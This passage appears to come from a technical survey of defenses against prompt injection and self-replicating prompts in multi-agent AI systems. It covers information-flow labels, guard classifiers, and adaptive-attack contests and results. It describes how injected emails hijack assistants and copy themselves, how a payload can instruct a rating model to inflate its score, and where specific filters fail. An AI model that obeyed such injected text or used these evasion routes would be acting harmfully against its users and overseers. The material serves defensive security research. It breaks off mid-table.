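Here x₁ to xₙ are all the texts in the model's prompt. *Causality Laundering* (2026) uses a rule of this kind, so a single untrusted ancestor lowers the trust level of all its descendants.

In the three-agent system, the supplier's document is labeled untrusted, so Reader's summary is too, and so is Planner's plan. When Sender tries to act on the plan, the software checks the label and refuses any action that needs trusted input. As with RTW-A, rewording the payload doesn't remove the label.

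*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) shows the risk of labelling text by only the last tool to handle it, much as LLM Tagging names only the last agent. The paper tested an agent whose memory ranked its sources by trust. A false statement from an untrusted web page never changed the agent's answer. When the same statement came through a trusted tool and took on the tool's rank, it changed the answer every time. The rate returned to 0% when the statement kept the web page's rank. However, the agent also ignored true corrections from low-ranked sources.

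Labels can also travel between agents. In a demonstration in *Agentic AI Defense* (2026), one agent read an untrusted instruction and passed it to another, and the software blocked the second agent's critical action. The label is lost if the agents exchange messages that don't pass through the software.

### FIDES and CaMeL

Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), applies inherited labels within one agent. It labels every message, tool result and planned action. Before any tool runs, the software compares the labels with a fixed policy that the model can't override.

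On its own, this would have the same drawback as RTW-A, since one outside email would make everything after it untrusted. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. Suppose Ana asks for a summary of her three latest emails and wants it sent to Ben:

1. The main model calls the email tool. The software stores the emails and gives the model only a placeholder name for them.
2. The main model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarize whatever is behind the placeholder. The software stores the summary behind another placeholder.
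3. The main model orders the software to send the second placeholder to Ben, and the software fills in the text.

The main model chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so the emails did not influence either choice. When the next step depends on an email's content, such as whether it asks for a meeting, the main model can request a yes or no answer. An attacker may be able to flip that answer but can't use it to send an instruction, because it contains only one bit.

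A second label lists who may read each text. If Ana and Ben may read one email, and Ben and Carla may read another, only Ben may read a text based on both. A policy that enforces this strictly would keep Morris II from sending Ben details he may not read.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. Without policy checks, attacks succeeded 152 times against a basic agent and 21 times against FIDES. No attacks succeeded against either agent when the checks were on. The table shows the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

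| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no checks | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% | 84% |
| Basic, with checks | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% | 42% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% | 50% |

FIDES completes about 8 percentage points more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks, but 34 points fewer than an unprotected one. Better models narrow the gap. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%. Other failures are by design, because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids.

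The result of zero depends on correct labels. Costa and colleagues marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every attack. A company would have to guess where attacks might come from, or label nearly all outside data untrusted.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, belongs to the same family. Costa and colleagues describe it as a system in which the main model writes its plan as program code and a separate model handles untrusted data. Shi and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, recommend systems like CaMeL as a complement to training, because a trained model can still act against its user.

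*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted this kind of design to agents that operate a computer. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of large commercial models. The main model plans every step in advance, so a malicious page can't add new ones. But the page can still influence which branch of the plan the agent follows, and some of these attacks worked even with extra defenses.

For self-replicating prompts, the most important gap in FIDES is that it passes some text along unread. If one of Ana's emails contains a payload, the second model may obey it and copy it into the summary. FIDES can then send that summary to Ben, because Ana chose the recipient and the policy can allow untrusted text in the body of a message. Costa and colleagues didn't count attacks that changed only the text without altering the agent's actions or leaking confidential data, so their count of zero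 doesn't rule out this kind of spread.

The payload can't pick recipients or use tools on Ana's side. If Ben's assistant also runs FIDES, the payload can't do so there either, but it may end up in Ben's next summary. It could pass through several protected mailboxes this way and do harm at the first unprotected one. A stricter policy could require every message to contain only trusted text, but then Ana's assistant could no longer send anyone a summary of her outside mail.

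## Guard models that classify messages before an agent reads them

A guard model classifies messages by their content, and the surrounding software blocks or cleans any that are classified as malicious. FIDES instead hides untrusted text from the main model without checking its content.

Fixed rules can catch some attacks, but they miss many of the careful ones. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) tested a rule-based detector on three public collections of attacks and found that pattern matching caught at most 35% to 45% of the subtle injections in outside content. Guard models learn from examples or use a language model's ability to interpret text, so they can also catch wordings that nobody wrote a rule for.

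### A small classifier with a threshold

Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documents two classifiers that developers can download and run themselves. The larger has 86 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the smaller has 22 million, so both are tiny next to the models that run agents. A check works as follows:

1. The software splits the message into segments of at most 512 tokens, or very roughly 400 English words.
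2. The classifier gives each segment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to be malicious.
3. If any score reaches a threshold, the software blocks the message.

In an example from Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, a plain greeting scores 0.001 and a blatant attack scores 1.000.

Meta trained the classifiers on harmless web text, ordinary requests to language models, and known injections and jailbreaks. It also added attacks it had generated and attacks testers had used against earlier versions.

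The classifiers count a text as malicious only if it explicitly tries to override earlier instructions. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for indirect injections, which *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes as instructions in outside data that a model carries out by mistake. Meta dropped that label because it was too broad to be useful. A payload that politely asks the reader to include a paragraph in the next email may fall outside the new definition, because it doesn't explicitly try to override any instructions.

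Meta also changed the training objective. The classifier computes two raw scores, *a* for harmless and *b* for malicious, and ordinary training raises whichever is correct. In the usual definition, the "energy" of a text is

E = −log(eᵃ + eᵇ)

Energy is very low when one of the classifier's raw scores is very high. Meta penalizes very low energy on harmless examples, which discourages the classifier from becoming too certain about harmless text that resembles its training data.

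Meta says this change is the main reason for a large improvement. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the first Prompt Guard caught 21.2% of attacks in a private English test, while the new 86M model caught 97.5% and the 22M model 88.7%. The AUC rose only from 0.987 to 0.998. As with Virtual Donkey, a nearly perfect AUC was a poor guide to how the filter would perform at a threshold someone might use.

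That test used direct jailbreaks. Meta tested injections in outside content with AgentDojo, the benchmark from the FIDES experiments. At a setting that reduced the agent's usefulness by 3%, the 86M model prevented 81.2% of attacks and the 22M model 78.4%. On an A100, a data-center chip, the larger model takes 92.4 milliseconds to check 512 tokens and the smaller takes 19.3.

These figures are somewhat worse for long messages. A 2,000-token email has to be split into four segments, and if each has an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the whole email has a 3.9% chance. A payload can also straddle two segments, so the classifier never reads it in one piece.

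*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger system in which Meta uses Prompt Guard 2 to protect its own products. The system also includes an experimental auditor that checks an agent's reasoning for signs that the agent's goal has changed.

Prompt Shields, the Microsoft filters that also offer spotlighting, run as an online service. Developers can scan what the user types and what the agent's tools return. The service either flags a text or doesn't, and developers choose whether to block flagged text or only log the detection. Mozilla.ai's *Azure Prompt Shields* points out that the service returns no probability, so developers can't set their own threshold.

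Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* says that the service works in real time and uses context to reduce false alarms, but it gives no rates for false alarms or missed attacks. Microsoft also suggests handling false alarms by exempting trusted sources from the scan, which has the same weakness against a worm as accepting only mail from known senders.

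Newer small guards are faster but still make many errors. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) presents a guard with 600 million parameters and a median delay of 14.3 milliseconds. On clean text, it flagged 2% of harmless inputs and missed 5% of malicious ones. When the inputs were disguised, both rates rose to 13%. A guard with 8 billion parameters flagged only 3% of harmless inputs on the disguised text but missed 21% of malicious ones.

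### A general model as judge

A developer can also skip the training and ask an ordinary language model for a verdict. Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, do this in four steps:

1. The software gives the guard model the outside text and asks whether it contains an injected prompt.
2. If the answer is yes, the guard writes out the part it considers injected.
3. The software searches the original text for those words in that order, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, and deletes the match.
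4. The agent receives what remains and continues with the user's task.

Deleting only the payload lets the agent finish its work, which blocking the whole message would prevent. The agent also receives no text written by the guard, so a payload that hijacked the guard could not use it to pass on a copy of itself. However, if the guard paraphrases the payload in step 2, the search in step 3 may find nothing to delete.

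Shi, Zhu and colleagues tested several guard models on AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 running the agent.

| Guard model | False-positive rate | Attacks missed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 54.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 11.2% | 15.7% | 6.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.23% | 0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56% | 0.13% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0.34% | 0.47% | 0.1% |

With GPT-4.1 as the guard, the agent completed 72% of its tasks under attack, compared with 64% without a guard. In the same test, a small trained classifier from ProtectAI flagged 28% of the clean text, and the agent completed only 30% of its tasks with that guard.

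Model size strongly affects a guard model's accuracy. Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in another comparison, flagged 63% of clean text. When it reasoned before answering, it missed 76% of attacks instead. Qwen3-32B made almost no errors of either kind. The wording of the request also matters, at least for older models. GPT-3.5 missed 60% of attacks at first. Adding a definition of prompt injection to the request cut that to 16% but raised false alarms from 0.06% to 11%.

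All the attacks in the table came from four well-known templates, so the error rates below 1% may not hold for other attacks. A capable model may recognize a famous template more easily than an instruction that someone wrote for a particular office. The researchers checked whether GPT-4.1 had memorized the benchmark and found little sign of it, but a model can learn a style of attack without memorizing any one example.

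They don't report how long a check takes. Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, measured 7.9 seconds for GPT-4o in a similar role, about 500 times as long as the small classifiers they tested. Current models and servers are probably faster, but a large model will still be slower than a small classifier.

### A test of whether a message can distract a model

*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives a model a trivial task with a known answer and checks whether the message makes the model fail, rather than asking a model to classify the message directly.

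1. The software picks a random seven-character key.
2. It tells a detection model to repeat the key and ignore the text that follows, and then adds the message.
3. If the key appears in the output, the message passes. If the key is missing, the model has probably followed something in the message, so the software flags it.

Write k for the key, s for the instruction to repeat it, x for the message and g for the detection model. The rule is

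flag x if k ∉ g(s ‖ x)

An attacker can't write the key into a payload in advance, because seven random capital letters have about 8 billion combinations.

An ordinary model makes a mediocre detector here, since it sometimes resists the injection and repeats the key anyway. Liu and colleagues therefore trained the detection model to be easier to distract. Let D(x) be the model's loss on message x, which is small when the model is likely to output the key. Training adjusts the model to minimize

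average D(clean messages) − average D(infected messages)

so the model repeats the key after clean text and loses it after an injection. Between rounds of training, a simulated attacker revises the infected messages to lower D while still making the agent obey. Three rounds were enough.

Training used 500 news texts paired with a request to summarize them, took about three hours on one graphics card and cost 90 cents. In tests on seven language tasks, such as summarizing and detecting spam, the detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. A check took 1.6 seconds with a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.7 seconds with a 1-billion-parameter model that was nearly as accurate.

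DataSentinel did much worse on AgentDojo. Shi, Zhu and colleagues found that it missed 48.8% of attacks there, although it flagged only 0.1% of clean text. They don't explain the difference. One possible reason is that AgentDojo's injections are instructions to take actions such as sending money. A detection model without tools can't take those actions, so it may just repeat the key.

The same problem could affect self-replicating prompts. An instruction that applies only when someone writes an email doesn't conflict with the task of repeating a key, so the detection model could output the key and the message would pass. Nobody seems to have tested this on DataSentinel. It would be worth testing because agents do most of their copying while carrying out other tasks.

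### Harmless text that looks like an attack

Several guards flag a programmer's harmless question about whether to ignore a warning in some code, simply because it contains "ignore", a word common in injections. Li and Liu call this over-defense. They built a test set called NotInject to measure it, along with a guard that they first named InjecGuard and later PIGuard.

To find the words that cause trouble, they ranked every word by frequency in a collection of harmless texts and again in a collection of attacks. For each word w they computed

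Δr(w) = rank in harmless texts − rank in attacks

A word that ranks 3,000th in harmless texts and 40th in attacks scores 2,960, the difference between the two ranks, which makes it a likely trigger. A language model and three people with security experience then removed words that had nothing to do with attacks. GPT-4o mini used the remaining words to write 339 harmless sentences, 113 each with one, two and three of the words. The researchers checked the sentences by hand.

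The table restates their accuracy figures as errors. The ordinary harmless texts and the attacks come from other public test sets.

| Guard | NotInject sentences flagged | Ordinary harmless texts flagged | Attacks missed | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 1 | 99% | 73% | 3% | 15 ms |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43% | 14% | 51% | 16 ms |
| Lakera Guard | 12% | 9% | 47% | 710 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 5% | 72% | 787 ms |
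| GPT-4o | 13% | 9% | 21% | 7,907 ms |
| PIGuard | 13% | 14% | 23% | 15 ms |

Prompt Guard 1 flagged nearly everything, so it caught nearly every attack. Llama Guard 3, which Meta designed to detect harmful content in general, raised few false alarms because it flagged so little.

PIGuard reduces over-defense with an extra training step. After training it on about 61,000 harmless texts and 16,000 injections, Li and Liu fed it every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single token can't be an attack, so each flagged token revealed a bias. They generated 1,000 harmless sentences containing these tokens, added them to the training data and retrained the guard from scratch. The retrained guard flagged 13% of NotInject sentences, down from 36%, and caught slightly more attacks.

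PIGuard improves on the older open classifiers, but it still flags one in seven ordinary, harmless texts, which would be too many for screening email.

Prompt Guard 2 does far better on NotInject than its predecessor. Mozilla.ai's *Prompt Guard 2* reports that the guard flagged 3.2% of the harmless sentences and caught 97% of attacks from Gandalf, a game in which players try to trick a model into revealing a password. But on another set of injections, its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.235. If the guard raised no false alarms on that set, it caught about 13% of the attacks. Meta's narrow definition of an attack may explain both the rare false alarms and the misses.

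False-alarm rates also depend on the harmless text. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) measured 0.6% for PromptGuard on its own set of harmless prompts. Neither that rate nor the 3.2% is a safe estimate for messages between agents, which are full of instructions. A coordinator may tell another agent to disregard the last draft, cancel a booking or use a new set of rules, all of which resemble the language of an injection.

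### One check at the entrance or a check on every message

A developer can use a guard model to check only outside text as it enters the system, or to check every message that any agent reads. Mozilla.ai's *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?* observes that most guard models are trained on a system's inputs and outputs rather than its internal messages. A guard that checks every message therefore works mostly on text unlike its training data.

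Suppose a task involves ten messages, one email from outside and nine messages between agents. A guard at the entrance makes one check, and a guard on every message makes ten. If each check has a false-positive rate f and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a task is

1 − (1 − f)¹⁰

At a rate of 1%, this gives 9.6%. A company running 100 such tasks a day would expect one false alarm a day from the guard at the entrance and ten from the guard on every message.

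The next table applies the formula to published rates. The times are for agents that wait for each check, and the PromptArmor row uses Li and Liu's timing for GPT-4o.

| Guard | False alarm in a task, one check | False alarm in a task, ten checks | Delay from ten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2, 22M | 1% | 9.6% | 0.2 s |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 1% | 9.6% | 0.9 s |
| PromptArmor with GPT-4o | 0.07% | 0.7% | 79 s |
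| DataSentinel, 7B | 0.1% | 1.0% | 16 s |
| PIGuard | 14% | 79% | 0.2 s |

The figures for ten checks are probably too high, because false alarms tend to cluster. If an email triggers the guard by mentioning a phishing attempt, the replies that quote it will probably trigger the guard too. False alarms would then affect fewer tasks, but each affected task would have several.

The extra checks improve coverage. A guard model placed only at the entrance cannot catch a payload that has already gotten past it, and it misses payloads that arrive by another route, such as a shared file or a newly installed skill. Large systems also have many entrances, since each agent with a browser or an inbox is one.

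Checking a payload several times with the same guard helps less than it would if the checks were independent, because a classifier gives the same score to the same text every time. Suppose the guard catches 90% of payloads and a payload has to pass three checks. Independent checks would let through only 0.1³, or one payload in a thousand. But if each infected agent copies the payload exactly, a payload that passes the first check will probably pass the other two, so close to 10% get through. The true figure lies somewhere between, because the surrounding text changes from message to message and can shift the score. Two guards of different designs would help more than the same guard used three times.

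As a compromise, software can use inherited trust labels to track which messages contain outside material, so that the guard checks only those. If three of a task's ten messages contain such material, a guard with a 1% false-positive rate would raise a false alarm in 3% of tasks instead of 9.6%. It would still check the payload at every hop that the labels cover.

### When the text influences its judge

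A guard has to read the payload to judge it, and a general language model may follow instructions in whatever it reads. Lee and Tiwari showed this risk in a simulated town, where a language model rated the importance of each memory from 1 to 10. The payload died out unless it got the model to raise its score.

Lee and Tiwari added a sentence to the payload that told any model rating it to give the highest score. They ran the rating 100 times with and without that sentence.

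| Rating model | Average rating without the sentence | Average rating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.94 | 10.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 1.00 | 9.84 |

Without the sentence, both models correctly treated the payload as unimportant, but adding the sentence reversed their judgment almost every time. Once an inflated rating got a payload recalled, each recall made the next more likely, because the memory system favored memories that an agent had recalled recently.

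Like the importance rater, a judging guard reads untrusted text and produces a verdict, and other software acts on the verdict without reading the text. An attacker could add a sentence for the guard, just as Lee and Tiwari added one for the rater. However, the rater was not a security filter, and both models are old.

Shi, Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 as both an agent and a guard. As an agent, it carried out about 55% of the attackers' goals, counting a goal as achieved if any of the four templates worked, but as a guard it missed only 0.13% of the injections. Asking a model to look for an injection evidently makes it much less likely to follow one. However, the four templates were written for the agent, and none was designed to get past a guard.

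A message can't instruct Prompt Guard 2 to return a particular verdict because the model only outputs a score, although unusual wording can still lower that score. DataSentinel uses its detection model's vulnerability to instructions to detect attacks, since a message that takes control of the model usually stops it from returning the key.

### A perfect score on 400 attacks

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that its guards stopped every attack in an evaluation with 400 attack instances. The paper tests two arrangements of language models and a simple filter based on fixed rules. In one arrangement, a coordinator classifies the user's input and refuses to pass on anything malicious. In the other, the main model answers first and a guard checks the answer.

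Half of the 400 runs had the guard switched off for comparison. In those 200 runs, 55 attacks succeeded, so most attacks failed even without a guard. No attack succeeded in the 200 runs with a guard.

The rule-based filter accounts for 100 of the 200 guarded runs, and its rules came from patterns in the same collection of attacks. Its perfect score therefore shows only that it blocks the attacks it was built to match. Each of the two multi-agent arrangements had 50 guarded runs, but these repeated only 15 different attacks. If those 15 were a random sample of a larger family, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to 18% for new attacks from that family.

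The paper reports that legitimate requests still worked, but it gives no false-positive rate, which matters because a guard that refused every request would also have stopped all 200 attacks. The two main models, ChatGLM-6B and Llama2-13B, were already old when the paper appeared.

The guards in the experiment recognized several kinds of attack, including requests to hand a task to another agent, which always succeeded without a guard. This is a useful first check that a filter works at all, but it doesn't show how well the filter would handle wordings outside the collection. Hossain and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the defense for future work.

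### OpenAI's case against relying on input filters

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) argues that better classifiers won't solve prompt injection. Early injections were direct orders hidden in a web page, but the most effective recent ones resemble social engineering, in which a con artist persuades an employee with a plausible story.

OpenAI's example is a 2025 email that posed as a routine follow-up about a company restructuring. It contained text saying that the reader's assistant had permission to look up employee details and submit them to an outside address. When the user made a matching request in tests, the attack worked half the time.

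According to OpenAI, filters placed between an agent and the outside world don't usually catch attacks this well developed. To classify such an email, a filter would have to detect a lie, often without the facts that would expose it. The sentence about permission is malicious only if the permission doesn't exist. Xiao used pairs of identical messages with different permissions to make the same point about replication checks.

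OpenAI gives no detection rates for these filters, so its claim that they usually fail rests on its experience. The argument is also weaker against a guard that receives more than the message. PromptArmor's design lets the guard compare a message with the user's task, so it could detect that a request for employee records is unrelated to booking a flight. In OpenAI's example, though, the user had asked the assistant to research emails about new employees, so the request for employee records fitted the task.

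OpenAI recommends limiting the damage that a deceived agent can do. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url tries to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either blocks the transfer or shows the user the information and asks for confirmation. This could stop a payload from stealing data, but it might do less to stop the payload from spreading, because the payload is the attacker's own text and emailing a colleague is normal.

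### Guards and self-replicating prompts

None of the published descriptions of Prompt Guard 2, Prompt Shields, PromptArmor, DataSentinel or PIGuard mentions training or testing on self-replicating prompts. Microsoft comes closest by listing "infecting other systems" among the goals of document attacks, but it doesn't say whether its examples include text that copies itself. Lee and Tiwari tested a self-replicating prompt against tags, marks and similar defenses, but not against guard classifiers. *Share-Borne AI Virus* tests a classifier against a spreading attack, but that classifier screens what an assistant saves to memory, not the messages the assistant reads.

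These guards may still catch many worms. Prompt Guard 2 was trained to detect jailbreaks, and Morris II contains one, so the guard would block the payload without detecting that it can spread. A payload that relied on a plausible request instead of a jailbreak would be harder to catch.

Self-replicating prompts include an instruction to copy, which ordinary injections lack, so a guard could learn to look for it. But harmless messages can include such instructions too. An office email may say "Please forward this to your team", and a notice about a fire drill may ask every manager to pass on the full text. A test set for worm detection would need many harmless messages of this kind, just as NotInject needed harmless sentences with the word "ignore". It would also need payloads from later hops, after several models had rewritten them, because most agents in an outbreak would receive those versions.

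## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defense

A test set of worm emails, however large, is static. A real attacker can read about the defense, try a message, see that it failed and write another.

### Why a near-zero score can mislead

Suppose a filter catches 99.9% of a fixed set of 1,000 attacks. Most filters return the same result for the same text every time, so the one wording it misses would get through on every attempt.

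Each attack *a* has some probability s(a) of succeeding. A static test estimates the average of s(a) over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who can try again looks for the attack with the highest s(a). That highest value can be 1 even when the average is 0.001.

If a filter blocks 99.9% of wordings, an attacker who tried them at random would need about 693 attempts for an even chance of getting one through, since 1 − 0.999⁶⁹³ ≈ 0.5. Feedback shortens the search, because the attacker can see from a near miss which parts to keep. With a self-replicating prompt, the attacker has to search only once, because infected agents then carry the working payload to every other mailbox that has the same filter.

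In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which Willison discusses, Nasr and colleagues found that stronger adaptive attacks bypass published defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Zhan and colleagues (2025) also used adaptive attacks to break published defenses for agents.

To interpret a test, a reader needs to know what the attacker knew about the defense and how many attempts the attacker had. A 1% success rate is much stronger evidence for a defense if the attacker knew how it worked and had a thousand tries than if the attacker had one blind try. Testers should also report how often the agent finished the user's task and how many harmless messages the filter flagged, since an agent that refuses everything is safe but useless.

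### The LLMail-Inject contest

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which Microsoft and its partners invited the public to attack a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, of which 208,095 were distinct. The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025 and drew 292 teams, which submitted an average of about 1,270 emails each.

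Each submission was one email, which the software placed in a simulated mailbox. A simulated user then asked the assistant to summarize recent mail or answer a question about it. The attack succeeded only if the assistant retrieved the email, the defense failed to flag it, and the assistant sent a message with the required content to an address the organizers had chosen. In the first three of the four levels, that content was a single word. In the fourth, the assistant had to leak a profit forecast from another email.

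The organizers combined the four levels with two models, Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o-mini, and five defenses, which made 40 separate challenges. The defenses were:

- spotlighting, with both delimiters and marking
- Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier
- TaskTracker, which compares a model's internal activations before and after it reads the emails and looks for signs that the model has changed tasks
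- a language model that judges whether an email contains an injection
- all of these at once

The organizers told the attackers how the mailbox search and the defenses worked, told them which requirements each attempt had met, and did not penalize failed attempts. They withheld the system prompt, the exact marks and the tool names, and the attackers could not read the assistant's answers. The organizers had set the detectors to flag fewer than 5% of harmless messages in a calibration test, so no detector could succeed by flagging everything.

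The table gives the results for the fourth level. The success rates are for GPT-4o-mini, but the attempt counts seem to cover both models.

| Defense | Teams that eventually succeeded | Average attempts before a team's first success |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields classifier | 60.0% | 55 |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% | – |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% | 165 |
| Judging model | 31.8% | 535 |
| All defenses together | 16.6% | – |

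Abdelnabi and colleagues prefer the share of teams that succeed to the share of submissions that do, because a team might spend hundreds of attempts on one challenge and then reuse the result elsewhere. One success after 535 failures is a rate of about 0.2% per attempt, which would make a defense look close to perfect in a static test. Yet nearly a third of the teams that tried to beat the judging model succeeded.

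The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so they understate the effort an attacker should expect to need. The number of attempts also varied widely between teams. The standard deviation for the judging model was 960 attempts, so some teams must have needed far more than the average of 535.

Combining the defenses helped, though less than it would have if the defenses had worked independently. In that case, the share of teams that beat all of them would have been

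0.600 × 0.529 × 0.440 × 0.318 ≈ 0.044

or 4.4%. The actual share was almost four times as high, probably because a team skilled enough to beat one defense was more likely to beat the others. It was still only about half the share that beat the judging model alone. The price is more false alarms, since three detectors that each flag 5% of harmless mail could together flag up to 15%.

Spotlighting seemed to work much better on Phi-3, where almost no attack succeeded in the three levels with more than two emails. Abdelnabi and colleagues suspect that Phi-3 couldn't properly read text in that format, so they consider GPT-4o-mini the more realistic case. Attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo may have failed for the same reason when Hines and colleagues gave it encoded text. Counting only failed attacks would make the defense look effective in both cases, so testers also need to measure task success.

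### A detector that caught 99.4% of attacks

After the contest, the organizers reran the detectors on the 25,323 submissions from the main phase that had made the assistant use its email tool. The judging model caught 99.4% of these attacks. TaskTracker caught between 76.1% and 94.9%, depending on which model's activations it used. Two versions of the Prompt Shields classifier caught 60.4% and 67.8%. Microsoft's own descriptions of the product don't include these rates. None of the detectors flagged any of the harmless synthetic emails in this test.

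The judging model caught 99.4% of the 25,323 attacks in the rerun and missed about 150, but 31.8% of teams beat it at the fourth level. These results are compatible because many of the attacks in the rerun were aimed at other defenses, and each team needed only one attack that got past the judging model.

The absence of false alarms is also limited evidence of the detectors' accuracy on legitimate email. The organizers had calibrated them partly on 300 synthetic emails. If the rerun used the same 300, the actual false-positive rate could be as high as 1%. Real office mail contains many instructions that a synthetic set may lack.

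A second phase in spring 2025 tested stronger defenses. The organizers updated the classifier and TaskTracker, rewrote the judging model's instructions, and added a blocklist that also covered paraphrases of earlier attacks. This time, no submission beat the combined defenses on GPT-4o-mini.

That is the best result for a filter in the contest, and the attackers were trying to beat it. But the second phase lasted only five weeks and drew 90,916 submissions, about a quarter as many as the first. It also left out the two levels in which the assistant searched the mailbox. Because the organizers changed so much at once, they can't tell which change caused the difference.

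The attacks changed too. The next table gives the share of tool-using attacks that each detector caught in the rerun.

| Detector | Main phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Shields, older version | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Prompt Shields, newer version | 67.8% | 48.7% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-3 | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker with Phi-4 | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| Judging model | 99.4% | 96.5% |

The classifier's performance fell while TaskTracker's improved, possibly because attackers have some freedom to disguise an email's wording, but the email must still divert the model from its task, which is what TaskTracker detects. If so, a detector that measures an attack's effect may stay effective longer than one that measures its style. However, nobody in the contest optimized an attack directly against the model's activations, which someone with a copy of the model could try.

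The contest emails also worked on models that no contestant had targeted. Abdelnabi and colleagues compared these results with the same models' scores on earlier benchmarks, which mostly repeat a few attack templates.

| Model | Attack success on earlier benchmarks | Attack success with contest emails |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0–22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 with high reasoning | At most 0.2% | 22.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B | Under 5% | 32% |

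Meta had trained SecAlign specifically to resist prompt injection. These reruns were also static tests, because nobody revised the emails for the new models. An adaptive attacker would probably succeed more often. The reruns mainly show how much a static score depends on who wrote the attacks.

The organizers then had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks from a catalog of techniques that had worked in the contest. Without any revision, 90 of them (18%) succeeded against GPT-5.4-mini and 10 (2%) against GPT-5.2. The 2% rate is low, but the attacks took no human effort beyond running the contest.

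### GPT-Red, an attacker trained by self-play

Human attackers are slow and expensive, so OpenAI trained models to carry out attacks instead. CyberScoop describes an earlier model that searched for weaknesses in the company's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas. The model sent each injection to a simulator that predicted how the agent would behave after reading it, then revised the injection.

GPT-Red learned by self-play, training at the same time as the models it attacked. It earned a reward for causing a genuine failure, such as a successful injection. The defending models earned a reward for resisting the attack and finishing their original task, because a defender rewarded only for resisting could succeed by refusing to do anything. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks to keep earning rewards.

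Each training scenario specified which text GPT-Red controlled, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counted as success. By the end of training, GPT-Red could break nearly every model it faced, up to and including GPT-5.5.

GPT-Red beat human testers by 84% to 13% in a copy of an arena built by Dziemian and colleagues, on scenarios it had not seen in training. OpenAI doesn't say how many attempts each side had, so some of the gap may come from persistence rather than skill, though defenders have to worry about both.

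Attackers don't need complete knowledge of a system. GPT-Red prepared its attack on an office vending machine run by an AI agent with only a description of the system and a simulated copy in which it could observe the agent's tool calls. The real agent then cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents and canceled another customer's order.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often on the company's hardest benchmark for direct injections as the best production model from four months earlier, which The Hacker News (2026) identifies as GPT-5.5. Attacks that imitate a model's own reasoning succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-5.1 and now succeed less than 10% of the time. On GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections work.

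The 84% figure is the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red found any working attack, while the 0.05% figure is the share of individual injections that worked, so the difference between them should not be read as a fall in the attack success rate. The attacks also differ, because in a direct injection the attacker usually addresses the model itself, whereas a self-replicating prompt arrives in outside content.

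OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol resists more than 97% of attacks in outside content on several benchmarks for browsing and developer tools. This is consistent with the attack success rates of roughly 3% to 4% that the company published in August. If attempts were independent, an attacker with a 3% chance of success per attempt would need about 23 attempts for an even chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 1,400 at 0.05%.

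The order of training also favored the defender. GPT-Red finished training first, and GPT-5.6 then trained on its attacks. GPT-Red can still revise an injection after it fails, so this test is harder than replaying old attacks. But GPT-Red never trained against GPT-5.6, as it had against the earlier defenders.

After training, Google's Gemini 2.5 resisted most old attacks but not newly optimized ones, which suggests that it could matter a lot whether the attacker has adapted to the defense. A better measure of GPT-5.6 Sol would be its failure rate against an attacker that had trained against it. OpenAI plans to train stronger versions of GPT-Red.

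OpenAI says that the extra training left the model's general abilities unchanged and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. It tested for excessive refusal, but its announcement gives no rates. The LLMail-Inject organizers did publish a limit on false alarms.

### Self-replicating injections in simulation

On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its automated attackers had found injections that copy themselves. According to Cross, the finding dated from June 27, when the company was preparing GPT-5.6. The researchers had required the injection to meet GPT-Red's usual goals and also to make the agent repeat the injection where others could read it.

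| Setting | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| Email | Included the whole injected message in its reply |
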